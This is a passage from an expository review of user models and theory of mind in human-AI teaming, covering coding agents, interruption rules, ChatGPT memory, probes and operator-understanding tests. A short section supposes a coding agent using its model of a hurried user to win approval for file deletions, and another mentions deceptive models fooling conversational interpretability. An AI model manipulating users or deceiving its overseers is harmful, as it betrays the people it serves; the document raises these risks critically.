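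*DPMT* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger benefit from a similar agent. The agent infers what its partner knows about the game, how they like to work and what they intend to do next. Thirty people played with it on three maps. They scored higher when the agent used its partner model than when it didn't, and rated it about 4 out of 5 instead of about 2.

However, the version without the partner model was very weak. In a separate test with people who followed a fixed strategy, it averaged 44, 23 and 9 points on the three maps, compared with 121, 101 and 104 for the full agent. An agent from earlier research scored 99, 60 and 87. DPMT uses a small, fast language model to choose actions and a larger one to model the partner, so removing the partner model also removes the larger model's guidance. The full agent's lead of 17 to 41 points over the earlier agent is a more realistic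 estimate of the benefit, although the two agents also differ in other ways.

*When Researchers Say Mental Model/Theory of Mind of AI* argues that researchers should study people and AI working together instead of giving psychological tests to the AI alone. Zhang and colleagues' results support this, because they differed between a scripted partner and people. The same paper notes that two-way communication sometimes lowers performance and suggests that pretending an AI has a theory of mind may hinder collaboration. The kitchen experiment doesn't support that suggestion, because teams with two-way messages scored lowest whether inference was on or off.

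### Feeling understood and understanding

After each game, participants rated their agreement with several statements from 1 to 5. With inference on, agreement with "I feel the agent understands me" rose by 0.34 standard deviations. Agreement with "I understand the agent" rose by 0.18, which is below the usual threshold for a small effect. Both differences were statistically significant.

These ratings are the players' own opinions, and nobody tested whether the players could predict the agent's next action. Many players judged whether the agent understood them by how well it coordinated with them, so ratings of the first statement may partly reflect how smoothly the game went.

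The published ratings are also inconsistent. Zhang and colleagues write that every group felt better understood with inference on, but in their appendix, the group in which only players sent messages rated the agent 3.59 with inference and 4.00 without. The appendix figures give an average gain of less than 0.1 points across all participants. If that group's two ratings were swapped by mistake, the gain is nearly 0.3, much closer to the reported effect.

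Participants' comments suggest why inference did so little to help them understand the agent. Some looked for regular patterns, such as the agent always doing one job straight after another. Others looked for a division of labour, such as the agent cooking beef because they were chopping lettuce. An agent that adapts to the player can strengthen a division of labour, but it can also break a pattern the player has just learned.

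The person's theory of mind about the AI may matter more than the AI's about the person. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), language models rated users' conversations with an AI for signs of theory of mind, such as tracking beliefs, taking another perspective and inferring goals. Users who showed no such signs had no measurable benefit from working with the AI, but the estimate (−0.07, 95% interval −0.84 to 0.70) is too uncertain to rule one out. Human raters also barely agreed on how to score the conversations, with a single-rater reliability of only 0.13.

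### Deciding whether to interrupt

The kitchen agent could stay silent, but it was not designed to compare the value of a message with the effort of reading it. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025) describes a system that makes this comparison. It monitors a person's screen and writes statements about her, each with a confidence score. For example, it might record that she is working on a particular section of a paper, with a confidence of 0.8. An assistant called Gumbo uses these statements to generate suggestions and decide which are worth showing.

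Let $p$ be the probability that a suggestion is useful and $B$ its benefit if it is. $C_{FP}$ is the cost of a needless interruption, and $C_{FN}$ is the cost of staying silent when the suggestion would have helped. Gumbo should interrupt if:

$$pB - (1-p)\,C_{FP} > -p\,C_{FN}$$

Rearranging this gives the lowest probability at which an interruption is worthwhile:

$$p > \frac{C_{FP}}{B + C_{FP} + C_{FN}}$$

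Suppose the delivery robot could tell its operator about the roadworks. If she hasn't heard about them, telling her gains 6 units and staying silent loses 3. If a needless message also loses 3, the robot should tell her whenever the chance that she hasn't heard is above 25%. If she is driving another robot by hand and a needless message loses 12, the threshold rises to 57%.

In Gumbo, a language model estimates all of these numbers from the statements about the user, so a mistake in the user model can also distort the decision to interrupt. Gumbo applies the rule to each suggestion separately, and its designers found that too many still reached the user, so they added a limit of one per minute.

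### A user model for a coding agent

A coding agent has more time to consult a user model than a chef in the middle of cooking. *ToM-SWE* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a second agent to model the developer. This agent stores past sessions, a summary of each one and an overall profile of the developer, which it updates after each session. When a request is unclear, the coding agent asks the second agent what the developer probably wants.

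Zhou and colleagues tested this on 500 real software problems, which they rewrote as vague requests from simulated developers with different habits. Using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, the coding agent solved 18.1% of the problems alone and 59.7% with the user model. Letting the agent search the old sessions itself was less effective than using the user model's summary of the developer's preferences. With the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, searching lowered the success rate from 18.7% to 14.4%.

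The benchmark probably makes the preferences easier to find than they would be in practice, because a language model had rewritten the real developers' sessions to fit each profile. Zhou and colleagues therefore also had 17 professional developers use the system in their own work for three weeks. The developers accepted 74.1% of its 174 suggestions unchanged and another 12.1% after changing them. Typical suggestions were to add tests for a new function or to keep an edit small. The system did worst when it had very little information.

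The study had no comparison group, and accepting a suggestion doesn't prove that it improved the code. But the developers saw each suggestion before the coding agent acted on it, so they could correct wrong guesses about their preferences.

### Using the model of the user to teach her about the machine

The kitchen and coding agents use their models of the user to do the task better. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes using a model of the user to help people understand the machine itself. In agentic interpretability, a language model talks with the user, estimates what she knows and misunderstands, and takes the initiative in explaining. Like model reconciliation, the method starts from what the person believes, but the user and the language model work out the explanation together.

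Suppose a user assumes that her coding agent always runs the tests before it changes a file. The agent infers this from her questions and explains that it runs them only when the project's instructions require it. It then describes a new project and asks her to predict whether it would run the tests there. Her answer shows whether she needs another example.

Kim and colleagues argue that a model with no information about the user has to guess what she needs or explain everything. A model that tracks her understanding can choose explanations slightly beyond what she could work out alone, as a good teacher does. They hope this could teach people ideas that no human has had, such as new chess strategies. They also treat the user's understanding as a goal, because they want people to keep up with increasingly capable AI systems.

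Kim and colleagues propose the method but report no experiment. They acknowledge that models often can't identify the causes of their own behaviour, so a patient and well-adapted explanation can still be wrong. They advise against relying on the method where a model may be deceptive and the stakes are high, and prefer to inspect the model's internal workings directly in those cases, because a conversation could miss important behaviour. They also suggest combining the two, with researchers altering parts of the model while it explains what has changed. A deceptive model would then have to keep its explanation consistent with what the researchers could see.

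Evaluation is difficult because the learner's replies determine what the model explains next. Kim and colleagues call this "human-entangled-in-the-loop". Two people who start with the same question may receive quite different explanations, which makes it hard to repeat an experiment or isolate what helped. Another language model can simulate the learner in cheap early tests, but researchers eventually need to test with real people.

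Kim and colleagues propose testing whether the person can predict the machine's behavior. Let $f(x,y)$ be some property of an input $x$ and the machine's output $y$, such as whether the agent ran the tests. The person predicts this property for new cases, and the researchers compare her prediction $\hat{c}$ with the true value $c = f(x,y)$. To show that the user model helped, they would also need a comparison group that received a good explanation written for everyone rather than tailored to each person.

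Kim and colleagues recommend ending each conversation with a written summary. Other people could then check what the model taught, which is otherwise hard because the conversation is private.

### The same information can serve persuasion

A model that can identify a person's misunderstandings can be used to correct or exploit them. *Language Models Model Us*, an online essay about how much language models can infer from a person's writing, points out that sustained deception requires a good model of the listener's beliefs. The deceiver has to know which statements the listener would not believe.

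Suppose a coding agent's user model records that she hates delays and rarely checks which files a command deletes. The agent could use this to put the list of files where she will notice it. It could also ask for permission when she is in a hurry and mention only how much time the command will save. Developers who train the agent to get more approvals reward the second approach as much as the first.

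In Zhou and colleagues' benchmark, simulated developers were sometimes highly satisfied even though the agent had failed. This happened at a rate of 21.5% with the user model and 8.8% without it. Zhou and colleagues read 44 of these cases and concluded that the simulated developers were rewarding careful investigation and clear communication, and had not been misled. Even so, a company that measured only satisfaction would overestimate how much the user model had improved the code.

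Huang, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity*, warn that companies could use detailed user models to tailor messages and target advertising. Zhou and colleagues recommend asking users for consent, telling them what the system stores, keeping as little as possible and letting them delete the data. These measures limit what an outsider or a later product can do with the data, but they don't prevent the agent from using what it learns about a user to manipulate them in the same conversation.

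### What a deployed assistant remembers

OpenAI's ChatGPT has a memory that carries facts about the user from one conversation to the next. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, analysed 2,050 memory entries from 80 people who had requested copies of their data under European privacy law and donated them to research.

ChatGPT had created 96% of the memory entries without an explicit request. The researchers identified requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "save", so they may have missed some indirect requests. They found personal data in 28% of the entries and psychological information, such as a fear of failure, in 52%. OpenAI's policy is that ChatGPT should not store sensitive information unless the user asks, but its memory contained health information about 35% of the participants.

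These percentages are approximate because another language model labelled the entries, and its labels for personal data matched human annotators' labels 74% of the time on average. Of the entries, 84% were directly grounded in what people had written in the conversation. For these users, how much the system stored was a larger problem than how much it invented.

Dash and colleagues also trained models to reword a user's question before she sends it, so that it reveals less about her. More than 94% of the reworded questions prevented the sensitive inference and kept the original meaning. Gumbo filters private information later, after reading the screen but before writing anything to the user model. For example, the filter should block a banking password. It identifies private information partly from what the user model already contains about the person's habits, so it may be less reliable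 for a new user.

### Letting people see and correct the model

ChatGPT users can review and delete their memories, and Gumbo has a page where users can edit, delete or add statements. Users can do this because both systems store the information as text. A language model also builds a representation of the user from the current conversation. This representation exists only in the model's internal activity, so deleting the memory "is a beginner" won't stop the model from inferring the same thing from the user's next question.

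TalkTuner, a chatbot with a dashboard beside the conversation, lets users see and change part of this impression. It shows the model's estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Its developers worked with Llama 2 Chat 13B, an open model whose internal activity they could read, and trained a linear probe for each characteristic. A probe is a simple formula that turns the internal state $h$ into a probability:

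$$P(\text{characteristic}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

The training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, and the function $\sigma$ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. When the user corrects an estimate, the software moves the internal state in a direction $v$ associated with the right answer, by an amount $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The model then continues from $h'$. For example, if the dashboard shows that the model represents an experienced engineer as a school pupil, she can change the setting and see whether the next answer is more technical.

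According to Huang and colleagues, a study of TalkTuner found that it improved transparency and the user's experience. They list eleven interfaces that show people a model's internal workings, but only TalkTuner and two others are for ordinary users. Those two, Neural Transparency and its successor for longer conversations, display the chatbot's own predicted personality traits, not what it infers about the user.

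Huang and colleagues also describe an imagined successor called Latent Mirror. In their example, a user notices that her assistant keeps recommending low-salt recipes and short walks. Latent Mirror finds that the model has inferred a chronic illness from a symptom she mentioned once, and shows her the passage. She can suppress the inference and compare the assistant's answers before and after.

That comparison matters because a probe can detect information that the model doesn't use. If the recipes stay the same after she suppresses the supposed illness, something else is probably causing them. Correcting a model's internal state also sometimes affects unrelated behaviour, so a designer should check that the correction changes the answers it should and no others.

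An operator at work needs to see only a small part of the machine's model of her. The delivery robot could show her the few entries that affect its behaviour, such as "has not heard about the roadworks" and "ignores routine messages", with the evidence for each and a button to correct it. She could also learn from the second entry why the robot had stopped messaging her.

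## Counting what the added model costs

Even if a user model has only two entries, such as "has not heard about the roadworks" and "ignores routine messages", someone has to keep both up to date and test what the robot does when one is wrong. A designer can estimate the cost of such work under five headings before building anything.

| Head | What to estimate | In the delivery example |
|---|---|---|
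| Computation | Extra cases for the planner, and seconds per decision | Planning a route at four levels of autonomy |
| Data and upkeep | Test runs or responses needed, and how often they go out of date | Testing the obstacle detector again after each release |
| Verification | New combinations of settings to check | Every set of autonomy levels the robot could learn |
| Operator attention | Minutes per shift spent reading, answering and correcting | Messages from ten robots |
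| New surprises | Situations that look the same to the operator but lead to different behaviour | No message, because there is no news or because the robot withheld it |

Rough estimates are enough at this stage, because two designs can easily differ by a factor of a thousand.

### Levels, explanations and beliefs about beliefs

Suppose the robot's planner has 10,000 states and ten actions, so it has 100,000 state-action pairs to evaluate. In Basich and colleagues' competence-aware planner, every action also has a level of autonomy, so four levels turn ten actions into 40. Each state also has to include the level the robot has just used, because the cost of an action can depend on it, so the 10,000 states become 40,000. The planner now has 1.6 million pairs to evaluate. In general, $L$ levels multiply the number of pairs by $L^2$.

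The computation needed for model reconciliation grows faster, because each additional difference between the robot's model and the operator's doubles the number of possible explanations. Twenty differences give $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, possible explanations. In the worst case the robot has to solve a planning problem for each, which would take about twelve days at one second per problem.

Chakraborti and colleagues timed the search for the shortest complete explanation on four block-stacking problems. When the models differed in three places, the search took between 2 and 19 seconds. When they differed in ten, it took between 48 seconds and almost two hours.

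Each level of beliefs about beliefs also multiplies the number of cases. Suppose five yes-or-no facts matter on a route, such as whether a road is closed. The operator could hold any of 32 combinations of beliefs about them. If the robot also tracks what she thinks it believes, there are 32 × 32, or 1,024, cases. Adding what she thinks the robot thinks she believes makes 32,768.

### Making the numbers smaller

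The planner doesn't need a choice of levels everywhere. In Basich and colleagues' campus simulation, the robot could drive unsupervised wherever there was no obstacle, and it chose a level only at crossings and doors. If 500 of the 10,000 states are at crossings or doors, allowing four levels there and one elsewhere reduces the number of pairs from 1.6 million to 460,000. If changing level carries no penalty and doesn't affect how the operator responds, the states don't have to include the previous level, and the number falls to 115,000. With a single permitted level for every action, the problem is no harder than the original one, but the robot can't choose its level.

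For explanations, search order matters most. Even with 20 differences, a search that tries shorter lists of corrections first finds an explanation with three corrections in at most 1,351 tests. The number of tests approaches the full million only when the operator needs most of the corrections, and she would probably not read an explanation that long. A designer could therefore stop the search at three or four corrections and offer her the full list of differences instead.

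The search for a monotonic explanation, which stays valid whatever the operator learns later, can also skip many candidates. If leaving out two particular corrections makes the plan look wrong, leaving out those two and a third can't give a valid explanation either. In Chakraborti and colleagues' tests with ten differences, this rule reduced the number of models to examine from 1,024 to between 32 and 128. The searches still took 5 to 18 minutes on block-stacking problems, while finding the shortest complete explanation took about two minutes or less. The monotonic search is too slow for an operator waiting at a screen, but the company could prepare explanations overnight for routes it uses every day.

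Abstraction means treating several details as one. If the 20 differences belong to four corridors, and the robot always explains a whole corridor at a time, only 16 combinations remain, but the operator may have to read about a door that doesn't matter.

Designers usually stop at one level when they model beliefs about beliefs. The model reconciliation methods represent what the operator believes about the robot, but not what she thinks it believes about her. This can cause trouble when she sees a closed road and doesn't report it because she assumes it is already on the robot's map. Showing her the map lets her check what the robot has recorded, and is much simpler than adding another level of modelling.

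### When to stop planning

A machine with a self-model also has to decide how much time to spend using it. Lin (2015), in *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, turns the rule of planning only while the gain outweighs the delay into a formula, the value of computation:

$$VOC(s) = Q(s, \text{act}) - Q(s, \text{think})$$

Each $Q$ is the expected total cost of reaching the goal after that choice, including the cost of thinking. The machine should think when the difference is positive. If the robot at the barrier sets off on its 14-minute detour at once, the total is 840 seconds. Planning for five more seconds should reduce the total to 825, so the value of computation is 15 seconds. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) addresses the same trade-off for language models, whose reasoning also uses time and energy.

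Calculating this value exactly is usually impractical. Lin proves that choosing perfectly between thinking and acting is at most polynomially harder than planning, so the extra work doesn't grow exponentially. But it still takes longer than solving the planning problem and may require running the planner to the end, which defeats the purpose. The machine would also have to decide how long to spend deciding how long to plan, and so on without end.

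Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, show that deciding how to divide computing time is hard even when the machine can predict exactly how much more thinking will help. In their example, a newspaper company has a few hours to improve its delivery routes in three cities. With five hours of computing, it can save at most 2.5 units, for instance by spending three hours on one city and two on another. With six hours, it can save 4 units by dropping that schedule and spending all six on the third city. This time-allocation problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

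The problem becomes easy if each additional hour saves less than the one before. Conitzer and Sandholm point out that planners often fail to meet this condition, because many spend their first minutes on preparation that improves nothing.

Uncertainty about the results makes the decision harder still. In another of their examples, a robot must find out whether the gap in front of it is a staircase, a hole or a canyon. If it has time for only one test, it should check whether it is inside a building, but if it has time for two, it should first drop an object and listen for it to land. The general version of this problem is PSPACE-hard, so computer scientists believe it is harder than NP-complete problems. These complexity results mean that designers have to settle for approximations or special cases, though Conitzer and Sandholm don't consider the results an argument against metareasoning.

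Lin's approximation assumes that the machine will plan for only one more step, and that this step will change its estimates by no more than the last one did. The machine repeats the calculation at every step, so it can still plan for longer. In a simulated windy grid where the starting plan cost about ten times as much as the best one, the method did better than every fixed amount of planning it was compared with. In another grid, where the wind usually blew the machine away from its goal while it planned, planning for one to three steps at the start and then moving was close to the best possible policy. Lin's method sometimes planned for too long in that grid and got stuck.

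A fixed time limit is therefore worth trying first. The designer can use recorded routes to measure how much a perfect stopping rule would save, and build a stopping rule only if the saving is large.

Monitoring also takes time. Cox and colleagues acknowledge that metacognition has "significant overhead and complexity". Their program MIDCA runs a cycle of monitoring and control after each of the six phases of its ordinary reasoning. A trigger that takes little computation, like the surprise index that determined when a wheeled robot repeated its self-assessment, avoids most of this work.

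### Evidence for the model, and keeping it current

A self-model needs evidence for every condition it covers. Suppose the company expects its obstacle detector to succeed about 90% of the time and wants to know the rate to within three percentage points. With $p$ as the expected rate and $e$ as the margin, the number of test runs for 95% confidence is about:

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, p(1-p)}{e^2} = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1}{0.03^2} \approx 384$$

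Estimating separate rates for wet and dry weather, for day and dusk, and for five kinds of barrier means testing 20 conditions, which takes about 7,700 runs. A six-point margin of error may be enough if the robot only has to decide whether to slow down, and it needs only a quarter as many runs.

A model that learns from the operator can collect evidence during normal work. Basich and colleagues note that their planner learns from help the person would have given anyway, so training it adds no work for her. The planner can learn faster by applying a response from one situation to similar ones, but this is risky. In their driving simulation, each distance to an oncoming car needed its own responses, because permission to edge out when the car was far away had no effect on the planner's estimates for other distances.

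All this evidence describes one version of the machine. If engineers retrain the detector, it may start recognizing mesh fencing and stop recognizing plastic barriers, while the self-model still warns about mesh. Basich and colleagues' argument that the person's responses will eventually stabilize also depends on the machine's abilities staying fixed.

One self-model may not fit every robot in a fleet. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) describes a diagnostic system installed at two hospitals and updated separately with local data. A doctor who works at both could enter the same symptoms and get different diagnoses. Delivery robots retrained separately in two cities could diverge in the same way, and each group would need its own tests.

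### A better machine and a worse team

An update also makes the operator's mental model out of date. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, tested this with online workers who had to decide whether objects were defective. An AI recommended an answer for each object, and workers could accept it or pay for a perfect answer, which left them with no earnings on that object. They earned 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one.

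Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so accepting all of its answers earned nothing on average. To make money, workers had to learn when Marvin failed, for example on blue squares. After 75 of the 150 objects, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For some workers the update introduced no new kinds of error, but for others Marvin began to fail on objects it had previously gotten right.

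Workers whose update introduced no new errors did better than they would have without an update. Those who faced new errors did worse than they would have with the old, less accurate Marvin, because they had to relearn when to trust it.

The payments show how large the loss can be. Suppose a worker knows exactly which 20 of every 100 objects Marvin gets wrong, so she accepts only the other 80 recommendations and earns $3.20. After the update, Marvin is wrong on only 15 objects, but in the worst case all 15 are among the 80 she still accepts. She now earns $2.60 from the 65 correct recommendations and loses $2.40 on the 15 wrong ones, which leaves her with 20 cents.

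Bansal and colleagues chose a high penalty to imitate work where mistakes are serious. Their participants could not become experts at judging the objects, whereas a doctor or an experienced robot operator might notice some of the new errors without first learning the pattern. The teams' performance stabilized again after the disruption, but in a hospital or on a road the damage could happen before then.

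To measure the problem in advance, Bansal and colleagues define a compatibility score. For an old version $h_1$ and a new one $h_2$, it is:

$$C(h_1,h_2) = \frac{\text{cases that both versions get right}}{\text{cases that } h_1 \text{ gets right}}$$

A score of 1 means that the update introduces no new errors. The researchers trained pairs of models to predict repeat offending, credit risk and deaths in hospital, using 200 examples for the old version and 5,000 for the new one. All the new versions were more accurate by a standard measure, but their compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76.

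Developers can penalize new errors during training by adding a term to the usual loss $L$:

$$L_c = L + \lambda_c D$$

Here $D$ is the new model's loss on the cases that the old one got right, and $\lambda_c$ sets how much those cases count. In Bansal and colleagues' tests, some compatibility was possible with almost no loss of accuracy, but high compatibility reduced accuracy. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) fits the penalty to each user's experience. Its best method improved the trade-off by 12.7% on average, with large differences between users. The company would then have to test a separate version for each operator, which could easily cost more than the improvement is worth.

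### Telling operators what changed

People don't reliably notice on their own that an update has made a machine worse. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), participants corrected an agent that collected coloured balls on a grid, then judged whether the updated agent was better. They tended to assume that their feedback had helped, even though they had been told that updates could make the agent worse.

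Some participants saw the old and new agents side by side on the grid where the agents' scores differed most. They recognized helpful and harmful updates more accurately than people who saw a random grid or the one they had given feedback on. Similarly, a delivery company could show operators the street corners where the old and new software behave most differently. To find those corners, it would have to run both versions on many routes and score the results. The researchers had a scoring rule that participants also knew, but a company may find it harder to put everything its operators care about into one score.

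Operators may also be slow to revise their view of the machine after they see its new behaviour. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found that people reacted too little to an AI's successes and failures, so their estimates of its accuracy improved slowly. It recommends displaying a record such as "8/10 factual responses verified this session". That count should restart after an update, because successes from the previous version would hide failures in the current one.

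### Checking a model that keeps changing

Testers can check a fixed rule once, but a learned self-model can take many forms. If the robot chooses among four levels of autonomy at each of 20 crossings, it could learn any of $4^{20}$ (about 1.1 trillion) combinations, too many to test. But if the level at one crossing doesn't affect what happens at another, testers only have to check each level at each crossing, which makes 80 cases. A designer should therefore keep the crossings independent, even if the robot would learn faster with a shared rule.

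Basich and colleagues warn that early tests can lead developers to overestimate a system's competence. Their rule that a person must approve each new level provides a second check, but only if that person has enough information to refuse.

Testers need to check what the robot does when its user model is wrong. If the model has 20 yes-or-no entries, reversing them one at a time takes 20 tests in each situation. These tests would miss faults that occur only when two entries are wrong, and checking every pair adds another 190. The most important safeguard is to make safety rules independent of the user model. If the robot always stops for pedestrians and always reports a collision, whatever it has recorded about the operator, nobody has to test those two rules again when the user model changes.

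### Minutes of attention

Designers can add up the operator's time in the same way. Suppose she supervises ten robots, and a new self-model makes each one send six confidence reports an hour. At 20 seconds per report, she spends 20 minutes of every hour reading. If the reports prevent two breakdowns an hour that would each have taken her five minutes to fix, she loses ten minutes an hour. Sending a report only when the robot's confidence changes might cut the reading to four minutes, and the model would then save her time.

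The estimate should include answering requests, correcting the user model and learning about updates. As the kitchen experiment suggested, messages can also distract people, which reading time doesn't capture, so the total is probably too low. The comparison also depends on safety, since preventing one serious accident may be worth many hours of reading.

### When adapting makes the machine harder to predict

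If three yes-or-no entries in a user model affect the robot's behaviour, the robot can act in up to eight ways on the same street. The operator can predict which one only if she knows the entries and what each does.

Adapting to the operator can therefore make messages both more accurate and less predictable. Suppose the robot reports every detour of more than five minutes and sends 20 messages in a shift, 12 of them useful. With a user model, it learns to withhold seven of the eight that aren't useful. At 15 seconds per message, this saves the operator less than two minutes. But if she can no longer assume that silence means there is no long detour, and opens the map ten times to check, at 30 seconds each time, she loses five minutes.

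Not every adaptive system confuses its users. *Investigating the effect of Mental Models in User Interaction with an Adaptive Dialog Agent* (2024) compared people's beliefs about three dialogue systems before and after use. Only two of eight beliefs about the adaptive system changed significantly, and in both cases the system had exceeded expectations. For example, people became more likely to think that it gave personalized answers. Users of a system that only retrieved answers to frequently asked questions changed three beliefs, including whether it could handle vague questions.

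The adaptive system matched the style of conversation each person expected, so people had little reason to revise their beliefs. This result is encouraging for designers who want to adapt the form of an interaction, such as how much detail a message contains, but it is less informative about a robot that changes when it will ask for help. Beliefs can also stay the same because they are vague, and users of the third system kept theirs partly because it gave them as little as they had expected.

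Microsoft's guidelines for human-AI interaction (2020) include "Update and adapt cautiously" and "Notify users about changes." The delivery robot could follow both by changing its message rules only between shifts and listing the changes when the operator logs in. The rules would stay fixed during her shift, but the robot would learn a little more slowly.

### Cheaper alternatives

A simpler machine may remove the need for a model. Bansal and colleagues found that people learned Marvin's errors more easily when fewer features determined them and when they weren't random. A less accurate machine can therefore be the better choice. At the experiment's payment rates, a worker earns $3.00 by accepting every answer from an AI that is right on 95 of 100 objects but fails unpredictably. With an AI that is right on only 93 but always fails on blue squares, a worker who has learned the pattern earns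 $3.72. The delivery company could compare two obstacle detectors in the same way.

The next thing to try is a fixed display, such as the line "misses mesh fencing at dusk" on the operator's screen. It needs no calculation while the robot is on the street, and an engineer can change it after an update. This works well if the detector has two or three known weaknesses. With 20 conditions that change along the route, the operator would have to match each warning to what the robot is facing, and a self-model could do this for her.

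Training takes up each operator's time rather than each robot's computation. A one-hour session for 30 operators takes 30 hours of operator time, and the company has to repeat it for new staff and after any update that changes the robot's errors. Basich and colleagues suggest a period at the start of deployment for people to watch the system and learn what it can do, with common criteria for when to approve or override it. Operators forget rules they seldom use, so training is least reliable for rare failures.

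The company can use all three together, and the added model has to improve on that combination. The company should also count some training in the model's price, because operators will have to learn what the robot's reports mean and when its behaviour depends on what it has recorded about them.

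## Testing whether operators understand

The delivery company can test operators with and without a self-model to find out whether it works better than training and a fixed display. The company first has to decide what to measure, because researchers use "understanding" for at least four outcomes.

| Outcome | What it means for the operator | How it can improve alone |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling informed | She thinks she understands the robot | A tidier screen raises her confidence but not the accuracy of her predictions |
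| Prediction | She can say what the robot will do | She learns that it misses mesh fencing, but still approves every route because she is in a hurry |
| Appropriate reliance | She uses the robot where it is good enough and steps in where it isn't | She takes over at each "bad confidence" label without knowing what is wrong, then gets stuck at the same barrier |
| Team performance | More parcels arrive safely and on time | Engineers improve the route planner, and she approves everything as before |

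In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) hypothesize that good, satisfying explanations help people form a good mental model, which leads to appropriate trust and better performance. Researchers who measure only satisfaction have to assume that the other outcomes follow. This is risky, because participants in Felder and colleagues' experiment much preferred the visual layouts of a reasoning text but judged its answer no more accurately with them.

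Engineers can make a similar mistake when they write requirements. The *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018) defines observability as appropriate transparency about what the automation is doing, and predictability as appropriate transparency about its future intentions and actions. A designer can build both into a display, but an operator who never looks at it gains nothing. A test therefore has to examine the operator's answers and actions as well as the display.

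### Freezing the simulation

The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley developed a way to test what an operator knows in the middle of a task. The experimenter stops a simulation at an unannounced moment, blanks the screens and asks what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. For the delivery robot, the questions could be:

1. Which mode is robot 4 in?
2. Why has it stopped?
3. What will it do when the pavement clears?

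Suppose robot 4 has slipped from yield mode to hold mode. An operator who answers "yield" and "it will move off" is confused about the mode, but nobody could have noticed this from her actions yet. The main advantage of freezing is that it can reveal this confusion early, whereas an experimenter who only watched would have to wait until the robot failed to move.

The experimenter can get the right answers to the first two questions from the simulator's log, and the answer to the third by letting the simulation run on without the operator to see what the robot does. An operator who guesses between two modes will be right half the time, so the test needs many freezes or questions with more possible answers.

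Blanking the screens makes the test partly a test of memory. An operator who doesn't remember the mode but knows where to find it may still do her job well. To measure that skill instead, the experimenter can leave the screens on and time her answer. Repeated questions about modes can also lead operators to watch the mode display more than they normally would, so the experimenter should mix in questions about other things.

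The method works only where someone can pause the action, so it can't be used on a real street. It also covers only the situations that come up in the session. An operator may know what robot 4 is about to do but not how it would behave in snow.

### Asking for predictions

Prediction questions can cover those other situations. Hoffman and colleagues list questions that lead people to seek an explanation, including "What will it do next?" and "What would it have done if x were different?" A tester can ask the operator the same questions and run the machine to find the correct answers.

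For example, the tester shows an operator a crowded pavement with a 12-centimetre kerb and asks what the robot will do. She correctly says that it will take a detour. The tester then lowers the kerb to 8 centimetres, keeps the crowd and asks again. If she thinks the crowd caused the detour, she will predict another one, but the robot will cross the kerb. The second, counterfactual question distinguishes two mental models that lead to the same answer to the first.

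A language model may act differently each time it receives the same task, so the tester should run each case perhaps 20 times and ask the user to predict how often the agent will, for example, run the tests before changing a file. The Brier score can measure the accuracy of the user's predictions, as it does for a robot's forecasts of its own success.

The percentage of correct predictions can be misleading when the machine rarely fails. Suppose it succeeds in 90 of 100 cases, and two operators predict each outcome.

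| | Always predicts success | Looks for failures |
|---|---|---|
| Successes predicted (out of 90) | 90 | 81 |
| Failures predicted (out of 10) | 0 | 6 |
| Correct predictions (out of 100) | 90 | 87 |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 75% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on the two kinds of case. For the second operator it is:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{81}{90} + \frac{6}{10}\right) = 75\%$$

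She knows much more about the machine, although she makes three more wrong predictions.

An operator who is good at the task can predict a competent machine's answer by working out the right answer herself. Only cases where the machine gives a different answer can show whether she also understands the machine.

Prediction tests don't measure how operators reason under pressure, because a direct question makes them stop and think, and nobody asks them one during a busy shift. A correct prediction also doesn't show whether operators know the cause, so the deletion test for reasoning text examined that separately.

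### Watching when people take over

To measure reliance, researchers must let the operator choose when to take over, and they need to know what would have happened if she hadn't. In a simulation, they can replay each situation with the robot left alone. The control proportion from the grid experiment measures how much of the driving the robot did, but not whether it should have been driving.

Let $H$ be the share of coming failures in which the operator takes over, and $F$ the share of harmless situations in which she does. Her ability to tell them apart is:

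$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

The function $z$ converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. If $d'$ is zero, the operator takes over equally often whether or not the robot needs her.

The same measure works for advice if $H$ is the share of wrong recommendations an operator rejects and $F$ is the share of right recommendations rejected. The operator described earlier made 75 correct decisions out of 100 with a basic display and 79 with a detailed one. With the basic display, she rejected 15 of 25 wrong recommendations and 15 of 75 right ones, so $d'$ is 1.09. With the detailed display, she rejected 10 of the wrong ones and 6 of the right ones, so $d'$ is 1.15. Her ability to tell right advice from wrong hardly changed, so the extra correct decisions came mainly from agreeing with the advice more often.

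An operator may take over at the right moment only because she followed a label or became bored, so the tester should sometimes ask what she expected to happen. Timing also matters, because a takeover one second before a collision is too late to help, even if it counts as a correct decision.

Testers should also compare the team's performance with that of the robot alone and the operator alone. If a new display raises the team's success rate from 79% to 83%, but the robot manages 85% by itself, the display has helped, but the company would still do better to run the robot without an operator.

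### Satisfaction and the illusion of explanatory depth

Hoffman and colleagues provide two questionnaires. Independent researchers use the first, the Explanation Goodness Checklist, to judge qualities such as clarity and precision before any user is involved. Users fill in the second, the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, after working with the machine. They rate, among other things, whether the explanation has enough detail, seems complete and helps them judge when to trust the machine.

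Hoffman and colleagues define satisfaction as how far users *feel* that they understand. The scale measures this feeling fairly consistently, with a Cronbach's alpha (a measure of how closely people's answers to the different items agree) of 0.86.

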